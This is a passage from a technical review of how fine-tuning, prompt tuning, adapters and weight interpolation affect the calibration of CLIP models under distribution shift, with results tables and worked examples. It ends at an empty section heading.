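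Tu and colleagues give more direct evidence that fine-tuning changes which features a model relies on. They tested CLIP on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and calculated the share of correct answers that followed the shape. For the ViT-B/16, the share was 0.473 zero-shot, 0.345 after plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.448 after contrastive fine-tuning with FLYP. The corresponding shares for the ViT-B/32 were 0.575, 0.401 and 0.561.

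FLYP thus preserved most of the model's preference for shape, but Tu and colleagues found that it increased calibration error. In Oh and colleagues' results, FLYP lowered the ViT-B/16's ECE under shift only from 0.2186 to 0.1836. The preference for shape is just one aspect of the features, but this is evidence that protecting them isn't enough to preserve calibration. One simple explanation is that contrastive training also minimises a negative log-likelihood through a softmax, so it rewards wider differences between the scores of the matching sentence and the others, just as cross-entropy does between classes.

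### Models that other people have fine-tuned

Tu and colleagues evaluated 44 versions of CLIP from other sources, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and EVA image encoders. Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set, including ordinary ImageNet. This makes it less likely that a single laboratory's choice of settings caused the damage.

These models used different training recipes from Oh and colleagues'. One ViT-B/16, fine-tuned from OpenAI's weights, reached 86% accuracy on ImageNet at the standard image size, compared with 81.5% for Oh and colleagues. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration therefore doesn't depend on one set of training choices.

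Some of the 44 models trained on ImageNet-12K, a larger dataset with many more classes, before training on ImageNet. This helped them recognise images that belonged to none of the classes, but it did not improve their calibration. Networks without CLIP pretraining showed no clear trade-off between accuracy and calibration, even those pretrained on large datasets.

A few of the fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts, even without recalibration. They may have started out poorly calibrated, since the open models trained on LAION had more room for improvement than OpenAI's transformers. Label smoothing or heavy augmentation during training could also limit confidence, as they seem to do in some newer ImageNet networks.

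Tu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning methods on four of OpenAI's models. FLYP increased calibration error more than LP-FT did. The ViT-B/16 results from Oh and colleagues agree with this, but in their ResNet-50 results FLYP had the lower ECE. WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, increased the error only slightly.

### Better than scratch, worse than zero-shot

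These results are consistent with the finding by Roschewitz and colleagues that fine-tuned encoders are better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, because the two studies use different baselines. Roschewitz and colleagues compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, which is relevant to a practitioner choosing between pretrained and random weights before training on the task's labels. Oh and colleagues use the zero-shot model as the baseline, to test whether further training makes its confidence less reliable. A fine-tuned model can have a lower ECE than a network trained from scratch and still have a higher ECE than the zero-shot model.

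No single experiment here establishes that full ordering. Oh and colleagues trained no models from scratch, and Roschewitz and colleagues report no zero-shot results. Tu and colleagues evaluated zero-shot CLIP, fine-tuned CLIP and networks trained only on ImageNet, but their conclusion that fine-tuning does harm is based on a comparison with zero-shot models. The tasks also differ, because CLIP is unusually well suited to ImageNet's everyday objects, whereas most of the evidence against training from scratch comes from scans, tissue slides and other specialist images.

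For a specialist task, the zero-shot model may have little practical value. A model that classifies only a quarter of skin lesions correctly is not a serious alternative to fine-tuning, even if it is well calibrated. The choice there is between starting from pretrained weights and starting from random ones, and pretrained weights are better. For photographs of common objects, the zero-shot model is a real alternative. On new images from the same source as the training data, the fine-tuned model's extra 13 points of accuracy easily outweigh its slightly higher ECE. But if most of the images will look more like ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet, fine-tuning on ImageNet adds little or no accuracy and makes the model's errors harder to detect from its confidence.

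Almost all the evidence comparing fine-tuned models with their zero-shot versions comes from OpenAI's CLIP and models trained in the same way. The 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues includes newer encoders but compares them only with models trained from scratch. Two of these encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, have no text encoder and so no zero-shot version. SigLIP has one, but fine-tuning it with cross-entropy would replace its pairwise sigmoid loss with a softmax over the classes, a larger change of objective than CLIP undergoes. Whether SigLIP would lose as much calibration as CLIP remains untested.

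## Prompt tuning and adapters

Prompt tuning and adapters often make calibration worse, even though they leave CLIP's own weights frozen and train only a small number of new parameters, usually on 16 labelled images per class. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the image encoder, which could explain why it loses calibration, but calibration can also get worse without those changes.

Researchers have tested these methods on two kinds of unfamiliar data. The first has the same classes in a new style, as in the ImageNet shifts. The second has new classes. To test this second kind, they tune the model on half of a dataset's classes, called the base classes, and test it on both halves. CLIP can classify images into the new classes given only their names, whereas an ordinary classifier has no output for classes missing from its training data.

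### Learned prompts

CoOp, a widely used form of prompt tuning, replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$. The text encoder turns these vectors and a class name into the text features for that class, and training adjusts the vectors to lower the cross-entropy on the labelled images. All classes share the same vectors, so tuning on the base classes also changes the text features of new classes.

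KgCoOp adds a second term to the loss, weighted by $\lambda$, that penalises the distance between the base classes' text features and those that a hand-written prompt gives. KgCoOp normally uses $\lambda = 8$, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the same as CoOp.

### Calibration on new classes

In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets with seven methods. For StanfordCars, they trained on 16 photographs of each of 98 car models. The table gives the ECE on StanfordCars and the average ECE over all 11 datasets.

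| Method | Cars, base classes | Cars, new classes | Average, base classes | Average, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| CoOp | 0.028 | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| KgCoOp | 0.114 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| MaPLe | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.058 |

On a dataset of car models, CoOp stayed calibrated on the classes it was tuned on (the base classes) but became badly calibrated on the others (the new classes), while KgCoOp showed the opposite pattern. Reliability diagrams for the same dataset in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* show that CoOp was overconfident on the new classes and KgCoOp was underconfident on the base classes.

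The pattern varies between datasets. On new classes of aircraft, CoOp's ECE was 0.284. Even KgCoOp's was 0.125, about twice the zero-shot model's. On new breeds of cats and dogs, CoOp was better calibrated than the zero-shot model.

Wang and colleagues also tested FLYP, which fine-tunes all of both CLIP encoders. Its average ECE on new classes was 0.133, slightly below CoOp's 0.138. FLYP was worse on cars (0.199 against 0.125) and better on textures (0.123 against 0.269). So tuning a few prompt vectors harmed calibration on new classes about as much, on average, as fine-tuning the whole model.

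### Why the text features spread apart

*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* traces CoOp's overconfidence to the text features. Cross-entropy rewards high similarity between an image and its own class name and low similarity between the image and other class names. CoOp keeps the image features fixed, so training pushes the text features apart. Text features for new classes also spread out because they use the same prompt vectors.

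The formula for CLIP's logits shows why this can raise confidence. If $z$ is the image's feature vector, $t_j$ and $t_k$ are the text features of two classes, all of length 1, and $s$ is the logit scale, the difference between the two logits is

$$s\,z^\top(t_j - t_k) \le s\,\lVert t_j - t_k\rVert.$$

When the text features of two classes are close together, the classes' scores for an image can't differ by much. Spreading the features apart allows a larger difference, but its actual size still depends on the image.

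The paper tests the explanation by varying the penalty strength $\lambda$ on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. As $\lambda$ rose, the average distance between neighbouring text features fell towards the zero-shot value, and confidence fell with it. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated tuning methods, because only $\lambda$ changed.

Visual prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the image encoder's input, and CLIP-Adapter, as the paper uses it, adds small layers that adjust the image features. On new classes from four datasets (flowers, cars, textures and actions), visual prompt tuning had an average ECE of 0.070 and CLIP-Adapter had 0.067. On the same datasets, the results from Wang and colleagues average 0.192 for CoOp and 0.052 for the zero-shot model. Most of the increase in calibration error on new classes therefore seems to depend on changes to the text features, though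 the two sets of results come from different papers.

However, although the spread of the text features may explain why CoOp's confidence stayed high on new classes, it doesn't by itself explain the lost accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* describes accuracy on new classes as nearly unchanged, but it reports averages of 74.3% for the zero-shot model and 61.7% for CoOp. The paper's ECEs imply that mean confidence on new classes was between 0.70 and 0.79 for the zero-shot model and at most 0.76 for CoOp, so average confidence may not have risen at all. CoOp made many more mistakes on new classes, and its confidence didn't fall to match.

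KgCoOp's underconfidence also has more to do with rising accuracy than the paper suggests when it says that KgCoOp keeps confidence at the zero-shot level. On base classes, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 82.3%. The ECEs imply that mean confidence rose too, but by less, from at most 0.73 to at least 0.76.

### A temperature from the wrong classes

Practitioners who tune a model on base classes can also fit a temperature on held-out images of those classes. For zero-shot models, a temperature fitted on one set of classes usually works for another. Wang and colleagues found that this transfer is much less reliable after prompt tuning. The ECEs below are averages over the new classes of all 11 datasets.

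| Method | No correction | Temperature from base classes | Distance-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| CoOp | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| CoCoOp | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| KgCoOp | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.043 |
| MaPLe | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.046 |

(CoCoOp is a version of CoOp whose prompt vectors depend on the image.)

KgCoOp shows the problem most clearly. It is underconfident on base classes, so the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence everywhere. On new classes, where KgCoOp was already roughly calibrated, the higher confidence nearly doubles the ECE. Of the seven tuning methods, only CoOp improved on average. The temperature lowered its ECE on new texture classes from 0.269 to 0.107 but raised it on new car classes from 0.125 to 0.158.

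Fitting the temperature on labelled images of the new classes lowered CoOp's average ECE on those classes to 0.076 but raised it on base classes from 0.030 to 0.131. CoOp needs different corrections for the two groups, so a single temperature can't calibrate both.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Distance-Aware Calibration, gives each new class its own temperature. They had noticed that the tuned model was most overconfident when it predicted classes whose text features lay far from those of the base classes. For a class with text features $w$, let $d(w)$ be the average distance to the five nearest base classes in the original model, and $d'(w)$ the same average after tuning. When the model predicts that class, the method multiplies all the logits by

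$$\gamma = \frac{e^{-d'(w)}}{e^{-d(w)}} = e^{-(d'(w) - d(w))}.$$

For base classes, $\gamma$ is 1. If tuning increases a new class's average distance from 0.7 to 1.0, $\gamma$ is 0.74, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.35. When the predicted class's logit is 3 higher than that of the only plausible alternative, this lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.90. Like any temperature, $\gamma$ doesn't change the predicted class.

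The method needs the names of the new classes but no images of them. It helped CoOp most, which makes sense because CoOp constrains its text features least. But CoOp's ECE on new classes remained well above the zero-shot model's, and on aircraft it was still 0.174. The method also lowered FLYP's average ECE from 0.133 to 0.104, so it can help after full fine-tuning too.

### Holding unrelated words in place

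A correction during training can also protect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* proposes Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), which uses nouns from WordNet, a large English lexical database. DOR removes the names of the base classes and keeps the nouns whose text features are most similar to theirs. At each training step, it draws a random batch of these nouns and penalises changes to their text features. The base classes' text features can still change, which avoids KgCoOp's main drawback.

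DOR lowered CoOp's average ECE from 0.146 to 0.065 on new classes and from 0.031 to 0.027 on base classes. With the new classes' names left out of the list of nouns, ECE on those classes was still only 0.068, so DOR doesn't depend on access to the test classes. Random nouns worked nearly as well as similar ones. On base classes, however, DOR raised CoCoOp's ECE from 0.036 to 0.042 and that of DEPT, another prompt-tuning method, from 0.060 to 0.077.

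DOR also raised CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 61.7% to 72.0%. This gain of 10 percentage points is larger than the 0.081 drop in ECE, so DOR may have improved calibration mainly by restoring accuracy. Distance-Aware Calibration adjusts only confidence and leaves accuracy unchanged. DOR is therefore the better choice for a practitioner who can retrain the prompt, because a correct prediction is more useful than a wrong one with suitably low confidence.

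### The same classes in new styles

Prompt tuning harms calibration less when the classes stay the same and only the style changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* tests CoOp tuned on 16 images per ImageNet class, again with ViT-B/16. Tuning lowered ECE from 0.019 to 0.011 on ordinary ImageNet images, but raised average ECE from 0.048 to 0.072 across four of the five ImageNet shifts (all but ObjectNet).

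The clearest evidence that tuning raised confidence comes from ImageNet-A, where accuracy stayed at 47.81% but ECE rose from 0.083 to 0.153. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell slightly, from 73.98% to 73.74%, but ECE dropped from 0.035 to 0.008, probably because the zero-shot model was underconfident on those images and tuning raised its confidence.

Murugesan and colleagues ran a broader test on the same four shifts, again with 16 images per ImageNet class. Besides learned prompts, they tested three adapters:

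- CLIP-Adapter passes CLIP's features through small added layers and mixes the result with the originals.
- TaskRes adds a learned adjustment to each class's text features.
- TIP-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images and compares each new image with them.

They attribute the miscalibration to a wider logit range, the highest logit minus the lowest. Their three corrections all return each image's logits to the range that the zero-shot model gives for the same image. If $l$ is the adapted model's vector of logits, $R$ its range, and $l^0$ and $R^0$ the zero-shot equivalents, the rescaled logits are

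$$l' = \frac{R^0}{R}\,(l - \min l) + \min l^0.$$

The added constants don't affect the softmax, so the formula is equivalent to using a separate temperature of $R/R^0$ for each image. ZS-Norm applies the formula during training, before computing the loss. Penalty doesn't rescale the logits but adds a term that increases the loss whenever a logit falls below the zero-shot minimum or above the zero-shot maximum. SaLS applies the formula only at test time, so it needs no retraining and can't change the predicted class.

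An invented image with three possible classes shows what rescaling can and can't do.

| Model | Cat | Fox | Dog | Range | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 24 | 23 | 20 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Adapted model A | 22 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Adapted model B | 24 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0.96 |

The zero-shot model, Model A and Model B all predict "cat". Model A's logit range is twice the zero-shot model's, which raises its confidence from 0.72 to 0.88, and SaLS restores the zero-shot logits exactly. Model B is even more confident, but its logit range is the same as the zero-shot model's, so SaLS leaves its logits unchanged.

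The measured results for ViT-B/16, averaged over the four shifts, include examples of both.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with ZS-Norm | ECE with Penalty | ECE with SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.15% | 0.048 | | | |
| CoOp | 58.41% | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| CoCoOp | 59.74% | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| TaskRes | 58.01% | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.61% | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
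| TIP-Adapter | 35.86% | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.410 | 0.444 |

(The paper's summary prints TIP-Adapter's accuracy as 25.86%, but its results on the four sets average 35.86%.)

CoOp and TaskRes became slightly more accurate but less well calibrated, so their confidence must have risen too far. CLIP-Adapter lost more than 6 points of accuracy, which could account for its whole increase in ECE. CoCoOp was no worse calibrated than the zero-shot model, and MaPLe was slightly better, with an ECE of 0.041, so adaptation doesn't always harm calibration under a change of style. The ResNet-50's calibration was more fragile. CoOp raised its ECE from 0.072 to 0.110 with almost no change in accuracy, and SaLS brought it back down to 0.078.

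TIP-Adapter's ECE was still 0.444 after SaLS had restored the zero-shot logit range. If TIP-Adapter was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.80, while the zero-shot model's was at most 0.62. The same range produced much higher confidence, so range can't be the only cause of the miscalibration. The result is extreme enough to suggest poorly chosen settings, and Murugesan and colleagues note that TIP-Adapter is sensitive to them.

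A narrower range doesn't always improve calibration. Halving the zero-shot range in SaLS raised the ECE of the ResNet-50 with CoOp from 0.078 to 0.244. The zero-shot range works as a target because the zero-shot model is roughly calibrated on these images. Where adaptation greatly improves accuracy, returning to that range could leave the model underconfident, as KgCoOp is on base classes.

### Tuning the prompt on each test image

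Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) uses no labels. For each test image, it makes a batch of 64 altered copies and takes one training step to lower the entropy of the predictions, making them more confident. The loss therefore rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

Murugesan and colleagues tested TPT with a ResNet-50 on 11 datasets. Average accuracy rose from 56.0% zero-shot to 58.0%, but average ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.113. On textures, ECE rose from 0.086 to 0.253. Adding SaLS to TPT lowered average ECE only to 0.093. C-TPT, a version of TPT designed for better calibration, had an average ECE of 0.063, and adding SaLS lowered it to 0.052, close to the zero-shot level.

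### One cause or several

The causes proposed for CoOp are largely the same process measured at different points. Cross-entropy spreads the text features apart, which allows larger differences between logits, and these raise confidence. Distance-Aware Calibration measures the spread for each class, and SaLS measures its effect on the logits for each image.

Not all of these explanations apply to other methods. An adapter that changes only the image features can widen the logit range without moving any text features, and TPT raises confidence without using cross-entropy. The logit range explains more of these cases than the text features do, but it is a cruder measure of confidence, as TIP-Adapter shows. The improvement from SaLS is also weak evidence about causes, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually improves calibration, whatever made it overconfident.

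Freezing the encoders may still help protect calibration when only the style changes. Oh and colleagues fully fine-tuned the ViT-B/16, which raised its average ECE on the same four ImageNet shifts from 0.073 to 0.204, a far larger increase than CoOp's. But they trained on all of ImageNet, while CoOp used 16 images per class, so CoOp's smaller increase could be due to less training, the frozen weights, or both. Wang and colleagues compared CoOp with FLYP directly on new classes and found no such advantage from freezing the encoders.

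## Interpolating the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but more overconfident on shifted data. Weight interpolation mixes the original and fine-tuned weights into a single model. This usually keeps the accuracy gained by fine-tuning and recovers part of the lost calibration. The size of the recovery depends on how the model was fine-tuned and the proportions in which the weights are mixed.

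### WiSE-FT

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed the best-known version, WiSE-FT. It has four steps:

1. Take a zero-shot model with weights $\theta_0$, including a classification head made from the text features of the class names.
2. Fine-tune it on the task's labelled data, which gives weights $\theta_1$.
3. Choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and average each weight with its counterpart: $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$.
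4. Classify new images with one network that uses the weights $\theta_\alpha$.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Training and prediction take no more compute than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The purpose of WiSE-FT was accuracy under shift, not calibration. The main results are for a large CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts |
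|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The mixture was more accurate than either component on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for each column with hindsight added only 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the data in advance.

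WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already classify, but a model pretrained on images alone has no zero-shot head. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore interpolates between a linear-probed model and an LP-FT model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the WiSE-FT formula to language models.

### Output averaging and model soups

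Weight interpolation combines the two models' weights into a single network, so the models must have the same architecture. Output averaging instead runs both models on every image and averages their logits or probabilities. This takes twice as much computation for each prediction, but it also works when the architectures differ.

If fine-tuning changes only a linear head, the two methods give the same result. With fixed image features $g$ and heads $W_0$ and $W_1$, the interpolated model's logits are

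$$g^\top\bigl((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\bigr) = (1-\alpha)\,g^\top W_0 + \alpha\, g^\top W_1,$$

which is the average of the two models' logits. Once fine-tuning also changes the encoder, this equality no longer holds exactly.

A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. *Model soups* (2022) proposes it as an alternative to training many models and keeping only the one with the best validation accuracy. All of the averaged models have trained on the task's labels, and all may have become overconfident in the process. The argument that WiSE-FT can remedy overconfidence depends on mixing in a model that never trained on those labels, so it doesn't apply to soups.

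The good results for ensembles may not carry over to weight interpolation. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks were well calibrated on corrupted images, but those ensembles averaged the networks' outputs, not their weights.

### Why two networks can be averaged at all

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a network that performs badly. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x)$, which always equals $x$ (relu replaces negative numbers with zero). Its hidden units have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order has input weights −1 and 1 and output weights −1 and 1, and also outputs $x$. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

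The problem is worse for large networks that start from different random weights. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpolating between the weights of two such networks gave accuracy no better than an untrained network's.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it starts from the pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little, so each hidden unit keeps roughly the same role. Earlier research had found that two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point are connected by a straight line in weight space along which error stays low. Wortsman and colleagues observed something similar between the starting point itself and the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, the interpolated model's accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least

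$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}_0 + \alpha\,\text{acc}_1,$$

where $\text{acc}_0$ and $\text{acc}_1$ are the accuracies of the two original models. Someone who used the fine-tuned model on a random share $\alpha$ of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest would get exactly this accuracy. The result is an observation, not a theorem, and it doesn't imply that calibration behaves equally well along the line.

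### Why interpolation should lower confidence

The argument that interpolation helps calibration starts with the logits. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the two models' logits for an image. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, the logits change approximately in proportion to the distance moved:

$$z_\alpha \approx z_0 + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta z_0 \cdot \Delta \approx (1-\alpha)\,z_0 + \alpha\,z_1.$$

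Interpolating the weights should then have nearly the same effect as averaging the logits, which lowers confidence most where the models disagree. In a task with two classes, the margin is the logit of the class that the fine-tuned model predicts minus the other logit, so the zero-shot model's margin is negative when it predicts the other class. The table shows two invented images at $\alpha = 0.5$.

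| The models | Zero-shot margin | Fine-tuned margin | Interpolated margin | Fine-tuned confidence | Interpolated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Agree | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.97 |

Suppose a shifted test set has 30 images like the first and 70 like the second, and the fine-tuned model is right on 12 of the 30 and 63 of the 70. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its mean confidence is 0.99, so its confidence gap is +0.24. Interpolation leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the gap to +0.17. The gap falls from +0.58 to +0.42 on the 30 images where the models disagree, but only from +0.10 to +0.07 on the 70 where they agree.

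The correction is in the right place but too small, because the fine-tuned model's margins are much larger than the zero-shot model's. If the fine-tuned margins were half as large, at 2 and 3, the interpolated margins would be 0.5 and 2. The predictions would be the same, but the overall confidence gap would be only +0.05.

Interpolation therefore improves calibration reliably only if the logits change roughly linearly, the fine-tuned model is often wrong where the two models disagree, and the two models' logits are of similar size.

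### How linear the logits are

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, analysed the difference between weight and output averaging in a network with two layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes both layers by small amounts. Its effect on the logits then has a part $L$, which comes from changing each layer separately, and a part $Q$, which comes from the product of the two changes. Applied to a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, their expansion gives

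$$\text{weight interpolation: } z_0 + \alpha L + \alpha^2 Q, \qquad \text{output averaging: } z_0 + \alpha L + \alpha Q.$$

The difference between them is $\alpha(1-\alpha)Q$. It is largest at $\alpha = 0.5$, where it equals $Q/4$, and small when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly.

This difference can favour weight interpolation. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the weights in both layers of a two-layer linear network, which makes the logits four times as large. Averaging the two models' logits at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives logits 2.5 times as large as the pretrained model's. Averaging the weights makes each layer 1.5 times as large, so the logits are only 2.25 times as large and the resulting model is slightly less confident than the averaged outputs.

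In real networks, weight interpolation and output averaging don't give the same predictions. Lin and colleagues compared them for CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Weight interpolation was more accurate on the ImageNet shifts, but no better than output averaging on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, whose classes differ from ImageNet's. The linear approximation therefore helps explain the direction of the change, but it can't predict the interpolated model's confidence exactly.

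Lin and colleagues explain the difference in accuracy by the features that the models share. In their simplified setting, a feature that both models use counts four times as much as a feature that only one uses when the weights are averaged, but twice as much when the outputs are averaged. This helps if, as they conjecture, the shared features are mostly reliable ones, such as an animal's shape, and the unshared ones are mostly unreliable, such as its background.

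### Whether disagreement marks errors

The accuracies that Oh and colleagues report for the ViT-B/16 put a limit on how often the fine-tuned model can be right when it disagrees with the zero-shot one. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the images on which they disagree. At most one model can be right on each of those. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of the images, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on that share is at most

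$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_1 - \text{acc}_0}{2d}.$$

On ImageNet-Sketch, the fine-tuned model is less than one percentage point more accurate than the zero-shot model. If they disagree on 30% of the sketches, the fine-tuned model is right on at most 51% of those. At the same rate of disagreement, the limit is 40% on ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and 72% on ordinary ImageNet images, where it raised accuracy by 13 points.

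Disagreement is therefore a good sign of error on most of the shifted sets, and interpolation lowers confidence where the fine-tuned model is often wrong. On ordinary ImageNet, interpolation may also lower confidence in many correct predictions. It can't do much about errors that both models make with high confidence.

With more than two classes, interpolation can also turn two wrong predictions into a right one. Lin and colleagues found this on a substantial share of the images in each ImageNet shift. Their example is a dog with camel-coloured fur, standing on grass. One model relies partly on the background and the other partly on the fur. The averages below use the logits from their example, multiplied by ten to make the confidences more realistic.

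| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on background | 4 | 6 | 0 | Cow | 0.88 |
| Relies on fur | 4 | 0 | 6 | Camel | 0.88 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 | Dog | 0.58 |

Both models assign some probability to dog, the correct class, but each predicts a different wrong animal. The average correctly predicts dog, with lower confidence than either model. Interpolation can therefore reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy as well as by lowering confidence.

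### When the fine-tuned model dominates

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only a linear head, keeping the encoder frozen, and compared the resulting model's margins with the zero-shot model's. The zero-shot model had the larger average margin under shift, and the fine-tuned model had the larger one on ordinary ImageNet. When the two models disagreed under shift, the interpolated model's prediction more often matched the zero-shot model's, except on ImageNet-V2. This pattern is close to ideal because each model had more influence on the kind of data where it was more accurate.

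Full fine-tuning produces a less favourable balance. In Lin and colleagues' plot of confidence against accuracy, a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 0.37 on ImageNet-A but a mean confidence above 0.7, whereas the zero-shot model was well calibrated. The fine-tuned model's larger logits give it more influence over the average, including on images it gets wrong.

Their theory treats the fine-tuned model's overconfidence as a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the weights of both layers, so it multiplies the logits by $\lambda^2$. In their example, each model uses two reliable features and three unreliable ones, and before this scaling each feature adds 1 to the logit of the class it suggests. If all three unreliable features mislead the fine-tuned model toward the same wrong class, it favours that class by a margin of $\lambda^2$. The zero-shot model's margin is at most 5, so it can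 correct this mistake when $\lambda = 1$ but not when $\lambda^2$ is above 5.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is Balanced Averaging (BANG), which prevents overconfidence during fine-tuning by using label smoothing, Mixup, or both, and then interpolates the weights as usual. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The table gives average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts for the ViT-B/16.

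| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | After interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Both | 56.6% | 64.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet after interpolation was between 81.5% and 82.1% for all four.

The gain from Mixup may come from interpolating with a better fine-tuned model, since Mixup raised that model's accuracy by 3 points and the interpolated model's by only 1.7. Lin and colleagues better isolated the effect of logit size by dividing the weights of the plainly fine-tuned model by a constant before averaging. This brought the interpolated model's accuracy close to BANG's without retraining, which supports the claim that large logits let the fine-tuned model dominate. However, these accuracy gains don't show how well calibrated the interpolated model is.

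### Calibrating the models before averaging their outputs

Averaging the outputs is a more direct way to balance the two models, because each can have its own temperature. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) fit each model's temperature on in-distribution data so that its mean confidence matches its accuracy, then average the models' probabilities. One model comes from standard training and the other from a method meant to improve accuracy under shift. In the ImageNet experiments, the first is a fine-tuned CLIP and the second is the zero-shot model.

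| Average over natural shifts | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The figures under shift cover 11 test sets of new places, new subtypes of the same classes, and new image styles. Kumar and colleagues also added three datasets with artificial shifts and measured the effect of the calibration step, which raised average accuracy under shift from 73.1% to 74.7%.

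On the three artificial shifts, the average is more accurate than the standard model but less accurate than the robust one. These shifts reverse a misleading correlation in the training data. For example, most water birds in the training images are on water, but the hardest test images show them on land, so the standard model's evidence favors the wrong class.

Kumar and colleagues prove that adding the two models' logits gives the lowest error of any way of combining their outputs if both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the outputs are independent given the true class. Under these conditions, averaging the logits instead gives the same prediction but can make the confidence too low. For example, suppose each model prefers the same one of two classes by a logit margin of 2, a confidence of 0.88. The correct combined margin is 4, a confidence of 0.98, but averaging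 leaves it at 2.

Two models with the same pretrained encoder are unlikely to be independent, so the correct confidence would usually lie between 0.88 and 0.98. Averaging still tends to raise accuracy more than confidence, which makes the average underconfident if the original models are calibrated and partly offsets any overconfidence they have.

Averaging probabilities rather than logits also limits how far one model's overconfidence can raise the combined confidence. In the earlier disagreement example, with margins of −1 and 4, averaging logits gives a confidence of 0.82 and averaging probabilities gives 0.63. If the fine-tuned margin rises to 10, averaging logits gives 0.99, while averaging probabilities still gives 0.63. The fine-tuned model's probability was already 0.98 and can't exceed 1, so a larger margin barely changes the average. Kumar and colleagues found averaging probabilities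 slightly more reliable under shift than adding logits, though they judged reliability by accuracy.

Calibrating the models beforehand doesn't keep them calibrated under distribution shift. After calibration, the standard model had an average ECE of 0.016 in-distribution and 0.113 under shift, compared with 0.023 and 0.068 for the robust model. Under shift, the standard model could be more confident than the robust one while being less accurate. Averaging still improved accuracy, so it doesn't require good calibration on the shifted data.

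Practitioners can't use the same procedure for weight interpolation, because dividing a model's logits by a temperature doesn't change its encoder's weights. BANG addresses the problem during training instead.

### The measured effect on calibration

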